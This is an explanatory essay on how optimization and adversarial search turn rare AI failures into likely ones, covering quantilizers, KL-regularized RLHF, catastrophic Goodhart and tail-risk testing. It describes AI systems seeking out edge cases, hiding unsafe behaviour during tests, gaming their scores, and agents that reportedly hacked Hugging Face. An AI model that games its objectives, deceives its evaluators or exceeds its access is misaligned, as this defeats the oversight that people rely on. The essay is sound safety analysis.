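# Why an optimizing adversary turns average-case safety into worst-case safety

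## The claim and its premises

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of it concerns future systems so capable that people might lose control of them. Anyone who calls a system safe has to say in what sense, and engineers usually give a failure rate. They test the design, count the failures and show that they are rare.

Some writers on AI hold that a low failure rate is almost useless as an assurance when a system is highly capable and has goals that its makers did not intend. They argue that such a system would search for its rare failures and use them, rather than meet them only by chance. An assurance would then be useful only if it covered every case, however unlikely.

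The claim belongs to a dispute over whether people can control advanced AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that they cannot, at least not with certainty. His preprint *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reduces AI safety to perfect security for every computer and network in the world, which he says is impossible. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he concluded that people can hope to make AI safer, but never 100% safe.

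The obvious objection is that nobody needs 100% safety, since people board aeroplanes and take medicines without it. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) considers a current form of this objection, that it may be good enough for AI systems to be approximately aligned, meaning that they behave approximately as people intend. Großmann agrees that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, but thinks that rare failures still matter. A system that people use millions of times will fail often even if its failure rate is tiny, one failure can spread if systems copy themselves, and competition may favour systems that drift away from what people wanted.

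The point about repeated use is arithmetic and doesn't involve a system that looks for its own failures. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second and failing once in a billion decisions would fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. An engineer could reduce this to about one failure every 32 years by making the system a thousand times more reliable.

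An adversary is an agent whose objective is served when the system fails. Making failures rarer is at best an unreliable defense against such an agent. Removing 999 of every 1,000 failures helps only if the remaining ones are harder for the adversary to find, and they may not be.

### Two kinds of guarantee

An average-case guarantee is a bound on how often a system fails when situations come from a stated probability distribution. With *D* for the distribution and ε for the bound, it has the form

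$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{failure at } x] \le \varepsilon .$$

A worst-case guarantee is a statement that no situation in a stated set *S* leads to failure, however rare that situation is:

$$\text{for all } x \in S:\ \text{no failure at } x .$$

Suppose a flawed electronic lock opens for exactly one of a million possible wrong keys. A passer-by who tries a wrong key at random has a one-in-a-million chance of getting in, so the lock has an average-case guarantee with ε = 0.000001. Somebody who tried a hundred random wrong keys every day would need about 27 years on average to get in. But a burglar who has studied the design and knows which wrong key works can open the door on the first try. The one-in-a-million figure is still correct, but it applies only to people who pick keys at random.

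The burglar's knowledge of the design matters a good deal. An equally determined burglar without it can only try the keys in order, which takes 500,000 attempts on average.

An adversary who chooses the situation also chooses the distribution over situations. An average-case guarantee holds only for the distribution *D*, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every distribution over *S*. If no situation in *S* leads to failure, then no distribution over *S* can produce a failure. If even one situation does, then failure has probability 1 under the distribution that puts all its weight on that situation.

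Even a failure probability of exactly zero may not guarantee worst-case safety. If the lock had a dial that could stop at any angle instead of keys, and one wrong angle opened it, a random spin would have probability zero of stopping there, but someone who knew the angle could in principle turn the dial to it. Yao calls a policy (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) perfectly safe if no input leads to harm, but measures its error by the share of inputs that do, and equates perfect alignment with zero error. Zero error does rule out harmful inputs when there are finitely many inputs and each has a nonzero probability, but not when the inputs form a continuous range.

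A worst-case guarantee does not have to demand perfection, because the definition of failure can include a tolerance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a useful example. Suppose that a system picks the policy with the highest score on a specified measure *G_S*, while people would really judge policies by *G_H*. If the two measures differ by at most ε for every available policy, the system's choice is at most 2ε worse, by people's own measure, than the best choice available:

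- The best policy by *G_H* loses at most ε when *G_S* measures it instead.
- The policy that the system picks scores at least as high on *G_S*, since the system took the maximum.
- That policy loses at most another ε on the way back to *G_H*.

On a scale from 0 to 100, with ε at 1 point, the loss is at most 2 points. An *average* error of 1 point does not guarantee this limit. Among a thousand policies, one worthless policy can have a score of 100 while the other 999 scores are off by only 0.9 points each. The average error is then just under 1 point, yet a system that picks the top score can choose the worthless policy. The paper also cautions that even the uniform bound does not establish safety if people's own measure leaves out something critical.

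### Where the argument comes from

The argument comes from computer security. Most programs contain errors, most of which appear only in unusual circumstances. An ordinary user who runs into one avoids doing the same thing again. *Paranoia is a Virtue*, a chapter of a guide to secure programming, explains that when a program guards something valuable, some users look for those unusual circumstances and create them on purpose. A rare error that is a nuisance in a drawing program can let thieves into a banking program.

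The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the corresponding habit of mind the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) wrote that security people think about how to make things fail, while engineers think about how to make them work. His example is SmartWater, a liquid containing an identifier unique to its owner. The owner paints it on valuables to prove ownership, but Schneier's first idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

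Eliezer Yudkowsky connected this with advanced AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. Coral, a security professional, describes a program that takes in one kilobyte at a time. There are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400, and Coral supposes that the program misbehaves on 10^100 of them, or about one in 10^2,300. A computer that had received a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang would have processed fewer than 10^27, and almost certainly none of them would have been bad. This is an extremely strong average-case guarantee, but Coral says that an intelligent adversary who understands the program may still be able to find a bad input.

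Amber, a philanthropist and the other speaker, takes this to mean that the programmer faces an opponent who may be smarter. Coral partly agrees, but thinks the optimization matters more than the adversary. Optimization means choosing, among many options, the one that scores highest on some objective, and it can drive a program into strange states even if nobody intends harm. The opponent's intelligence also makes no difference if the program has no bad inputs.

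Yudkowsky then divides the security mindset into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder part is distrusting one's own assumptions. An ordinary paranoid protects a password file by hiding it, encrypting it, and hiding the encryption key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys instead of one would add little, since an attacker who has got past the file system to read two of them can probably read the rest. Someone with the full security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, so the scheme no longer depends on attackers being unable to read the file.

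Coral expects that something else could still go wrong even with hashing, so the dialogue does not claim that only worst-case guarantees count. Yudkowsky wants a safety argument that rests on as few assumptions as possible. His lesson for AI is that nobody should build a system that searches for ways to hurt people and then rely on the search finding nothing.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from a former online encyclopedia, comes closer to the claim by using the logical quantifiers "there is" and "for all". A bridge engineer succeeds if there is one design that stands up, while a cryptographer needs a design against which all attacks fail. This is harder to achieve and also harder to confirm, since a long record of failed attacks does not prove that the next one will fail. Even here, "all attacks" means all the attacks the opponents can think of, which is a weaker condition than all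 possible attacks.

### The claim about AI

Yampolskiy's focus on the worst case resembles the argument from an adversary but has a different basis. He writes that in AI safety, as in cryptography, the worst case is "the most interesting one" because it shows the least that a full solution would require. By the worst case he means the hardest *kind of system*, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he leaves average-case control problems for future work. Someone who accepted his choice of system could still ask for either an average-case or a worst-case guarantee about it.

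Yampolskiy's other statement is about stakes. He writes that where AI could have existential impacts, such as human extinction, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether an adversary causes the failure or it happens purely by accident.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies a similar idea to standards of evidence. Most AI research reports average performance, and a success rate of 99.9% would often count as excellent. For a safety claim, Navaie argues, the 0.1% of failures is more informative, because a catastrophic failure could be among them. Navaie's example of a strict standard is aviation, which has a design target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose such a number for AI, because nobody has the base rates to support one. The account also includes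 an adversary that acts on the evidence. If a model can hide unsafe behaviour during a test, passing the test is weaker evidence of safety. Four of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot sample reported worst-case or adversarial results, but ten papers are too few to say much about the field.

The clearest statement of the whole argument is in Yao's section "Adversarial Optimization by Default", part of a single-author preprint mainly about how hard it is to find and verify safe systems.

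Yao begins with an objection from computer science, that it might be enough for AI systems to be safe in typical cases, just as it is enough for Quicksort to be fast in typical cases. Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, needs roughly *n* log *n* steps for a typical list of *n* items but around *n*² steps for an unlucky one. For a million items, that means tens of millions of steps or a trillion. Programmers use it anyway because unlucky lists are rare. Yao replies that highly capable systems are powerful optimizers, and that when their objectives conflict with human values they seek out edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". This is like running Quicksort on lists arranged by someone who wants it to be slow.

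Yao argues that greater capability makes the problem worse. A more capable system can do more damage when it fails, which lowers the failure rate that society will accept. It is also better at finding failures that a less capable system would miss. And it may behave well in tests while keeping a different objective, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

Yao's theorems assume this conclusion and do not prove it. In the formal part of the paper, an agent counts as safe only if someone has proved that no possible input leads it to cause catastrophic harm. Yao defends that assumption with the passage on adversarial optimization. Yao also uses the passage to defend the reliance on worst-case *complexity*, but it is less suited to that purpose. Verification is hard in the worst case if some systems are hard to verify, and a system may well seek out dangerous situations without being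 hard to verify.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Residual failures exist. After all safety measures, some action or situation still leads to failure.
2. Such a failure serves the system's objective.
3. The system can find such a failure and bring it about.
4. One is enough. A single failure does damage that nobody can accept or undo.
5. Therefore only worst-case guarantees count.

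Premise 1 is false if no failure remains. Yampolskiy grants that this is possible for very simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program, whose source code people can verify with certainty. He thinks a complete check is out of reach for anything much larger. Denying premise 1 means asserting a worst-case guarantee, so anyone who accepts premises 2 to 4 must either have that guarantee or expect the failure. Critics who agree that complex systems always keep some flaws have to look for the mistake later in the argument.

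Premise 2 is false if the system has no objective that the failure would advance, as would be the case if its makers had given it the goals they intended. Arbital's page makes the same point, that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, and calls this a large "if". Premise 2 is also false when the system breaks down or behaves erratically in a way that helps nobody. Yao's argument requires that the system's objectives conflict with human values, although the words "by default" suggest that capability alone makes a system an adversary. The condition is easy to meet when the adversary is a person, because a human attacker who tries to make an AI system misbehave wants the failure by definition.

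In an intermediate case, a system optimizing for a high score may reach it by a route that nobody intended and cause harm as a side effect. The harm is not part of its objective, but the harmful route still raises its score.

Premise 3 is false if the search is too hard. Finding the failure may take more computing power or knowledge than the system has, or more attempts than it can make before somebody notices. The determined burglar who knows nothing about the lock is in this position. Coral says only that an adversary *may* find the bad input, and the kilobyte example depends on that word. A system may also find a failure but be unable to reach it. Yao writes of a system that searches for inputs, but a deployed system usually chooses actions rather than its own inputs, and those actions have to bring about the situation in which the failure occurs.

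Premise 4 is an assumption about stakes, and many failures do not meet it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, people were able to investigate afterwards and identify it as a "misalignment incident". People have long disagreed about whether the failures that matter most would also leave time for repair. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the premises of guests on a long-running podcast, including Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have before, while Yampolskiy holds that existential risks, unlike ordinary breaches of computer security, allow no second chance. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement to different views on how fast capability will arrive and whether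 failures are recoverable. The argument from an adversary assumes premise 4 and does not settle either question.

The step to the conclusion can fail even if all four premises are true. It treats average-case and worst-case guarantees as the only kinds on offer, and there is at least one more:

$$\text{for all } x \in S:\ \Pr[\text{failure at } x] \le \varepsilon .$$

Here the probability comes from chance inside the safeguard rather than from how often different situations arise. A customs officer might open each parcel with a probability of one in ten, using a draw that nobody can predict or influence. A smuggler who knows everything about the procedure except the outcome of the draw still faces the same one-in-ten chance with every parcel. If safeguards for AI systems can work like this, the word "only" in the conclusion is too strong.

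## How optimization makes rare failures likely

A one-in-a-million failure can become likely if a system acts a million times, or if it searches through a million options before acting once. The arithmetic is nearly the same, and discussions of AI risk often conflate the two. But unlike repeated action, searching involves selection, so it makes failures more common only if they score well on the criterion the system uses to choose.

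### Volume, selection and aim

If each action fails with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a million actions is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\% .$$

This is the effect of volume, which Yao's calculation is also based on. Making each action a thousand times more reliable would reduce the 63% to 0.1%.

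Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives the simplest illustration for selection. A number drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives about 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from zero in either direction.) But someone who picks the *largest* of 1,000 such numbers has a 3% chance of getting one above 4. The chance rises to 27% with 10,000 numbers and 96% with 100,000, and with a million it is practically certain.

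Both calculations give the probability that a large batch contains at least one rare item, but the system uses the batch differently in each. A system that carries out a million actions without searching for failures commits one failure on average. If it instead searches a million options before every action and picks a failing one whenever there is one, it fails on 63% of its actions, or about 632,000 times in a million actions.

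The condition "picks a failing one whenever there is one" is easy to overlook. In Garrabrant's example it holds automatically, because the rare event is a high number and the selection is for high numbers. He goes on to claim that "any optimization at all messes with small probabilities and errors drastically", which is too strong. If failure has nothing to do with the score, then

$$\Pr[\text{failure} \mid \text{score in the top fraction } q] = \Pr[\text{failure}]$$

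for every *q*. Choosing the tallest of a thousand people does not make it any likelier that the person was born on a Tuesday.

The effect also depends on how the failing options score compared with the rest. Suppose that one option in a million fails and the scores of the other options follow a normal distribution. The table gives the failure rate when a system picks at random from the best options.

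| How the failing options score | Failure rate among the best 1 in 1,000 | Failure rate among the best 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower on average | 1 in 46 million | 1 in 230 million |
| The same as other options | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| One standard deviation higher on average | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Same average, but twice the spread | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 115 |
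| Three standard deviations higher on average | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 26 |
| Always above every other option | 1 in 1,000 | certain |

The claim that optimization turns rare failures into certain ones applies to the bottom right corner. If failing options have a real advantage of one standard deviation in score over the rest, even choosing from the top millionth of options leaves the failure rate at 1 in 11,000.

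Failing options can become a problem even if they are no better on average than the other options. If their scores vary more, some will score much worse than the other options and some much better, and strong selection discards the bad ones. This may well be typical of unconventional plans. Most of them are poor, but a few of the plans that score best on any given measure will be unconventional.

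If failing options tend to score badly, selection makes the system safer, as the top row shows. For example, an engineer who picks the strongest of many bridge designs is less likely to end up with one that collapses.

The same distinction applies when one system checks the answers of another. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong, and that a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. Then 90 out of every 91 accepted answers are right. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that this kind of calculation assumes errors are made without regard to the checker. If the answering system optimizes for acceptance, the relevant figure becomes the acceptance rate of the wrong answer that the checker is most likely to accept, rather than the 1% average. If there is a wrong answer that the checker always accepts, and the system gives it whenever it would otherwise be wrong, then only 47%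 of accepted answers are right, even though the checker performs as well as before on the errors used to measure it.

A failure rate measured at one level of optimization is a poor guide to the rate at another. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an optimizer that shifts probability smoothly towards higher-scoring states as its power increases. Of the four states in the example, D scores highest and C comes next. At power 1, both C and D are more likely than they were at the start, but at power 10 only D is. A failure in the position of C would therefore become more common and then rarer as power increased, while a failure in the position of D would keep becoming more common.

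Strong selection also makes the outcome very sensitive to small changes in the objective. Garrabrant considers picking, from a set of random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499. The best possible pick is 1, which is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. With ten numbers to choose from, the pick is near 1 only about 51% of the time. With 10,000, it is near 0 about once in a billion times. If the target moves from 0.499 to 0.501, the pick from 10,000 numbers is near 0 almost every time, while the odds with ten numbers barely change. An error of 0.002 in the objective would therefore be hard to notice in tests with only ten numbers.

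### Limiting the selection

One remedy for failures caused by selection is to select less strongly. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that does this, called a quantilizer. It ranks the available options by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the best one (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The options come from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human would be to take them.

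The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of option *a* under the base distribution. Leaving aside ties at the cut-off, the quantilizer picks *a* with probability

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The division by *q* is there so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the consequence that *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*, ties included. Adding this up over all the options that fail gives

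$$\Pr_{Q}[\text{failure}] \;=\; \sum_{a \text{ fails}} Q(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a \text{ fails}} D(a) \;=\; \frac{\Pr_{D}[\text{failure}]}{q} .$$

With a base failure rate of one in a million and *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer fails at most once in 10,000 times.

The bound doesn't depend on how the failing options score, so it holds even if they are all at the very top of the ranking. A quantilizer therefore turns an average-case guarantee over actions into a worst-case guarantee over objectives. An engineer who knows the base failure rate doesn't need to know whether the system's objective favours the failures.

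The same limit can be stated in bits. Narrowing the options to the best 1 in 2^*k* takes *k* bits of optimization and multiplies the probability of any event by at most 2^*k*. The maximum factor is 1,024 for ten bits and 1,048,576 for twenty, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain. Picking the best of *n* random draws similarly multiplies a probability by at most *n*. If the selection picks a failure whenever one is present, a million draws raise a one-in-a-million chance of failure to the 63% from before, because 37% of such batches contain no failure.

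These bits measure how narrow the final choice is, and are a poor measure of the work that went into it. The burglar who has studied the flawed lock needs 20 bits to single out one key in a million, and gets them all from the design without trying any keys. In Yudkowsky's example of the one-kilobyte program, about one input in 10^2,300 is bad, so singling out the bad ones takes about 7,600 bits. Testing 10^27 random inputs supplies only about 90 bits, so the rest would have to come from understanding the program.

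The limit applies to average harm as well as to probabilities. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that picking from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. She also showed that a quantilizer reaches the highest score of any strategy that keeps to a given guarantee of this kind, because it raises the probability of the best options as far as the limit allows and drops the rest. A strategy that takes an action with zero probability under the base distribution has no guarantee, because nothing is known about that action's hidden harm.

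### What critics say about quantilizers

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the approach "in some ways very appealing" and compares it to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The picker can trust the heap without trusting any individual apple. But Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a trusted heap would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also worry that the people in charge have an incentive to keep lowering the parameter *q*, because lowering it will seem to improve performance while it raises the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails.

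The guarantee is also useless unless failures are already rare. If 2% of ordinary human actions in some setting would cause the failure, the bound for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is 200%, so every action it takes might cause the failure. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low value.

Repetition is a more serious problem. When a single bad action is enough for a failure, the risks of separate decisions at most add up. A quantilizer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per decision has a limit of 10% over 1,000 decisions. But some failures need several steps, and then the factors multiply. If a system quantilizes each of *T* steps separately, the probability of a whole sequence can rise by a factor of

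$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T} .$$

Suppose a catastrophe requires six particular choices in a row, each of which a human would make one time in ten. A human would make all six one time in a million. If each choice fills the top tenth of the ranking at its step, a system that quantilizes at *q* = 0.1 makes all six every time. Even a system that only avoids the worse half of its options at each step can multiply a probability by a million in 20 steps.

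One way to avoid this is to quantilize once, over complete plans, which brings the factor back to 1/*q*. But the system then chooses from plans that humans might have produced from start to finish, and a plan in the top 1% of those is a much smaller improvement than a hundred steps that are each in the top 1%. A quantilizer's safety comes from using few bits of optimization, but doing a long task well seems to require many bits.

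Demski and Garrabrant add that quantilizing is unlikely to survive self-improvement, because nothing in particular makes a quantilizer build successors that are also quantilizers. MIRI's announcement partly answers this by pointing out that a quantilizer will seldom hand over control to an unrestricted optimizer if doing so is very improbable under the base distribution. This is correct because quantilizing multiplies the probability of any event, including a handover, by at most 1/*q*. After a handover, however, the limit no longer applies to anything the successor does.

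Carey tested quantilizers on three simple tasks in which the measured score differs from what the designer wants. In one, a car between two hills earns points for being far to the right, but the designer wants it to reach the finish quickly. In another, a hopping robot earns points for leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which a player can collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that simply maximized the score did badly by the designer's standard in all three tasks. For instance, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over.

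The quantilizers, which learned from the better-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximizers every time. In the hopping task, the strictest quantilizer (*q* = 0.01) also did clearly better than a system that copied *all* the demonstrations, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system. With five training runs per system and three toy tasks, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the gain over imitation may be small.

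Carey also shows that the guarantee on average *value* holds only if there is a limit on how far the measured score can understate an action's true value, though it may overstate it by any amount. Without this limit, huge hidden benefits in some human actions might offset huge hidden harms in others, and the quantilizer could drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. Only exact imitation avoids this risk. The bound on failure *probability* doesn't need the condition, because no action can fail with a probability below zero.

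### Why limiting the average is weaker

Developers of language models rarely use quantilizers, but many use a different limit on optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Because the predictions contain errors, the developer adds a penalty for moving far from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With *P*₀ for the original model's probabilities and *P* for those of the trained model, it is

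$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_{x} P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)} .$$

The KL divergence of the trained model from the original model is the average, over outputs the trained model produces, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier training made each output. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Averaging makes a great difference to rare events. The cheapest way to raise a failure from probability *p* to probability *α* is to scale up all failing outputs by one factor and scale down all the others by another, which costs

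$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p} .$$

For small *α*, the first term dominates, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses it as an approximation. If *p* is one in a million, a budget of 1 nat allows *α* to reach 9.5%, so training can make the failure 95,000 times more likely. This fits the budget because the logarithm of 95,000 is only about 11.5 and has a weight of just 9.5% in the average.

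A limit of 1 nat on the *largest* log ratio, which is the kind of limit a quantilizer obeys, would let no probability rise by more than a factor of 2.7. There are also measures in between. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies training with Rényi divergences, a family that gives large ratios more weight than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2, for example, averages the ratios first and takes the logarithm afterwards. The highest failure rates that a budget of 1 nat permits are:

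| What the 1-nat limit applies to | Failure that began at 1 in a million | Failure that began at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the log ratios (KL) | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Log of the average ratio (Rényi, order 2) | 0.13% | 0.004% |
| Log of the largest ratio | 0.0003% | 0.0000003% |

Under a limit on the largest ratio, making the original failure a thousand times rarer makes the final one a thousand times rarer too. Under a KL limit, the same improvement lowers the ceiling on the final failure rate only from 9.5% to 5.9%, so most of the benefit of the engineering work is lost.

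These figures are ceilings, and training may stay far below them. When a developer maximizes the reward *U* minus *β* times the KL divergence, the best possible solution is

$$P(x) \;\propto\; P_0(x)\, e^{U(x)/\beta} .$$

If failing outputs score *g* points more than all others, the odds of failure increase by a factor of *e*^(*g*/*β*). A one-in-a-million failure becomes as likely as not when *g* is about 13.8 times *β*, but its probability hardly changes when *g* is well below *β*. Here too, the effect depends on how strongly the reward favors failure. If the reward can only vary within a range of *R* points, the formula implies that no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of *e*^(*R*/*β*). For a range of 1 point and *β* = 0.1, this cap is about 22,000, which would keep a one-in-a-million failure at or below 2.2%. With *β* = 0.05, the cap is about 485 million, too high to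 limit the probability of that failure. Developers also often adjust *β* during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, in which case they don't know the cap in advance.

Kwa and colleagues also study how much true value a model loses on average when its reward contains errors and a KL penalty is the only protection. They find that the loss depends on the tails of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. They prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true value. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

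A numerical example illustrates the construction behind the proof. Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*², which is a heavy tail. One output in a million then has a reward above 1,000. Raising the probability of such outputs to 1% adds at least about 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of outputs with rewards above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Making the exploits rarer and more extreme can bring the divergence as close to zero as desired. If the tail is exponential instead, so that the chance of a reward above *t* is *e*^(−*t*), outputs with rewards above 1,000 are so improbable that producing them 1% of the time requires a divergence of almost 10 nats.

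Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty increases true value without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit. *The power of selection* (2022) concentrates on the normal distribution because a sum of many small random influences is roughly normal. If a measure consists of true value plus an equally large amount of normal noise, the option that measures best out of a million will be about 6.9 standard deviations of true value above average on the measure, and about 3.4 above average in true value. The buyer gets only half the measured advantage, but the option is still excellent. With heavy-tailed noise, the highest measurements are almost all noise, and the same selection gains almost no true value.

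Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case is realistic. Most of their tests suggested light tails, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models but are weaker evidence about the much larger systems of 2026. Their positive result also requires the errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt.

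More recent work makes the same distinction. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* credits Mroueh and Nitsure (2025) with guarantees for KL-regularized training under light tails, and repeats that a KL limit can fail completely under heavy tails. It also proves that a Rényi limit prevents unbounded reward inflation for a broad class of tails, including some heavier than exponential.

However, these results about averages don't protect against a rare catastrophe. A light-tailed reward model can still score some harmful output 14 times *β* above the rest, and that output may become common enough to matter while average quality looks excellent. Someone who wants assurance about a specific rare failure needs either a limit on the ratio or knowledge that the failure scores badly.

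### Errors in the objective

The difference between a limit on the average and a limit on every case also applies to errors in the objective. If the measured value of every policy is within *ε* of its true value, a system that picks the policy with the highest measured value loses at most 2*ε*, as proved in the previous section. This bound holds regardless of how many policies there are or how hard the system searches, so more optimization cannot push the loss above 2*ε*.

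If the error is bounded by *ε* only on average over a base distribution, stronger optimization allows a larger overestimate. *Embedded Agency* gives the bound for a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution. In the worst case, all of the error falls in that fraction, so the quantilizer overestimates the value of its choice by at most *ε*/*q* on average. Setting *q* to *ε*/*r* therefore keeps the expected overestimate to at most *r*. As *q* goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity.

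In the earlier example of a thousand policies, a system that picks the top-scoring policy always picks the worthless one. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 100 policies chooses it 1% of the time, and its expected error is about 1.9 points, well below its limit of 10.

People usually estimate average error by testing policies that somebody thought to try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that an error that appears small on those policies may be much larger on the ones that optimization reaches. It also points out that a large error can be harmless. If a measure overstates the value of every policy by exactly 50 points, it still ranks them correctly, so a system that maximizes it loses nothing. The harm comes from errors that differ between policies and favour some of the bad ones.

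### No adversary and no certainty

This mathematics does not require an adversary, as Garrabrant says explicitly of his own argument, which concerns optimization in general. *Embedded Agency* lists four ways in which optimizing a measure can go wrong, and only one involves an agent that deliberately manipulates the measure. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that is less good than one would expect from its height. Strong optimization may also reach unusual options for which a once-reliable measure no longer works. Or the measure may accompany the goal without causing it, as umbrellas accompany rain, so that increasing the measure does not advance the goal. *Embedded Agency* predicts that deliberate manipulation will appear last as optimization gets stronger, so a system may do a lot of damage through selection alone before hostile intent becomes a question.

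Garrabrant wants a deep formal understanding of how AI systems work, comparable to what engineers have of steam engines and rockets. He doesn't think people should insist on certainty that a system will be safe, which he calls "an impossibly high standard".

A puzzle in Garrabrant's essay helps explain how someone can reject the demand for certainty and still take selection seriously. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. No number above 2 is known to do the same in every base from 2 to 6. Nobody has proved that such a number doesn't exist, but none has been found among numbers of up to 2,000 digits, and a rough probability estimate makes one extremely unlikely. Garrabrant says he would rather stake the world on there being no such number than accept a 1% chance of destroying it. A reader objected in the comments that this undermines the essay, since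 even a superintelligence can't find a number that doesn't exist.

Selection can make a rare harmful option likely to be chosen, but it doesn't raise the probability that harmful options exist. If 1% of a system's options are harmful and those options score highest, picking the best of a thousand will almost certainly produce harm. If there is a 1% chance that the system has any harmful options at all, the risk stays at or below 1% however hard it searches.

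## What random tests miss and deliberate search finds

Since selection cannot create harmful options, much depends on whether a system has any. The usual way to find out is to try the system on randomly drawn inputs. Suppose an engineer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, a clean result like this has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives

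$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

By the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in *n* tests can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. A limit of 1% therefore takes 300 clean tests, and a limit of one in a million takes three million. Confirming the aviation target that Navaie mentions would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. One failure in the *n* tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

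Even a very low failure rate can allow a huge number of failing inputs. If Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program passed 10^27 random tests, the rule would put its failure rate below 3 in 10^27, which still allows more than 10^2,381 bad inputs. That limit also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

Tests of a language model can sample its answers as well as the requests, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests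 got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures depend on a very accurate judge, which was another model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

### Rare failures can be close by

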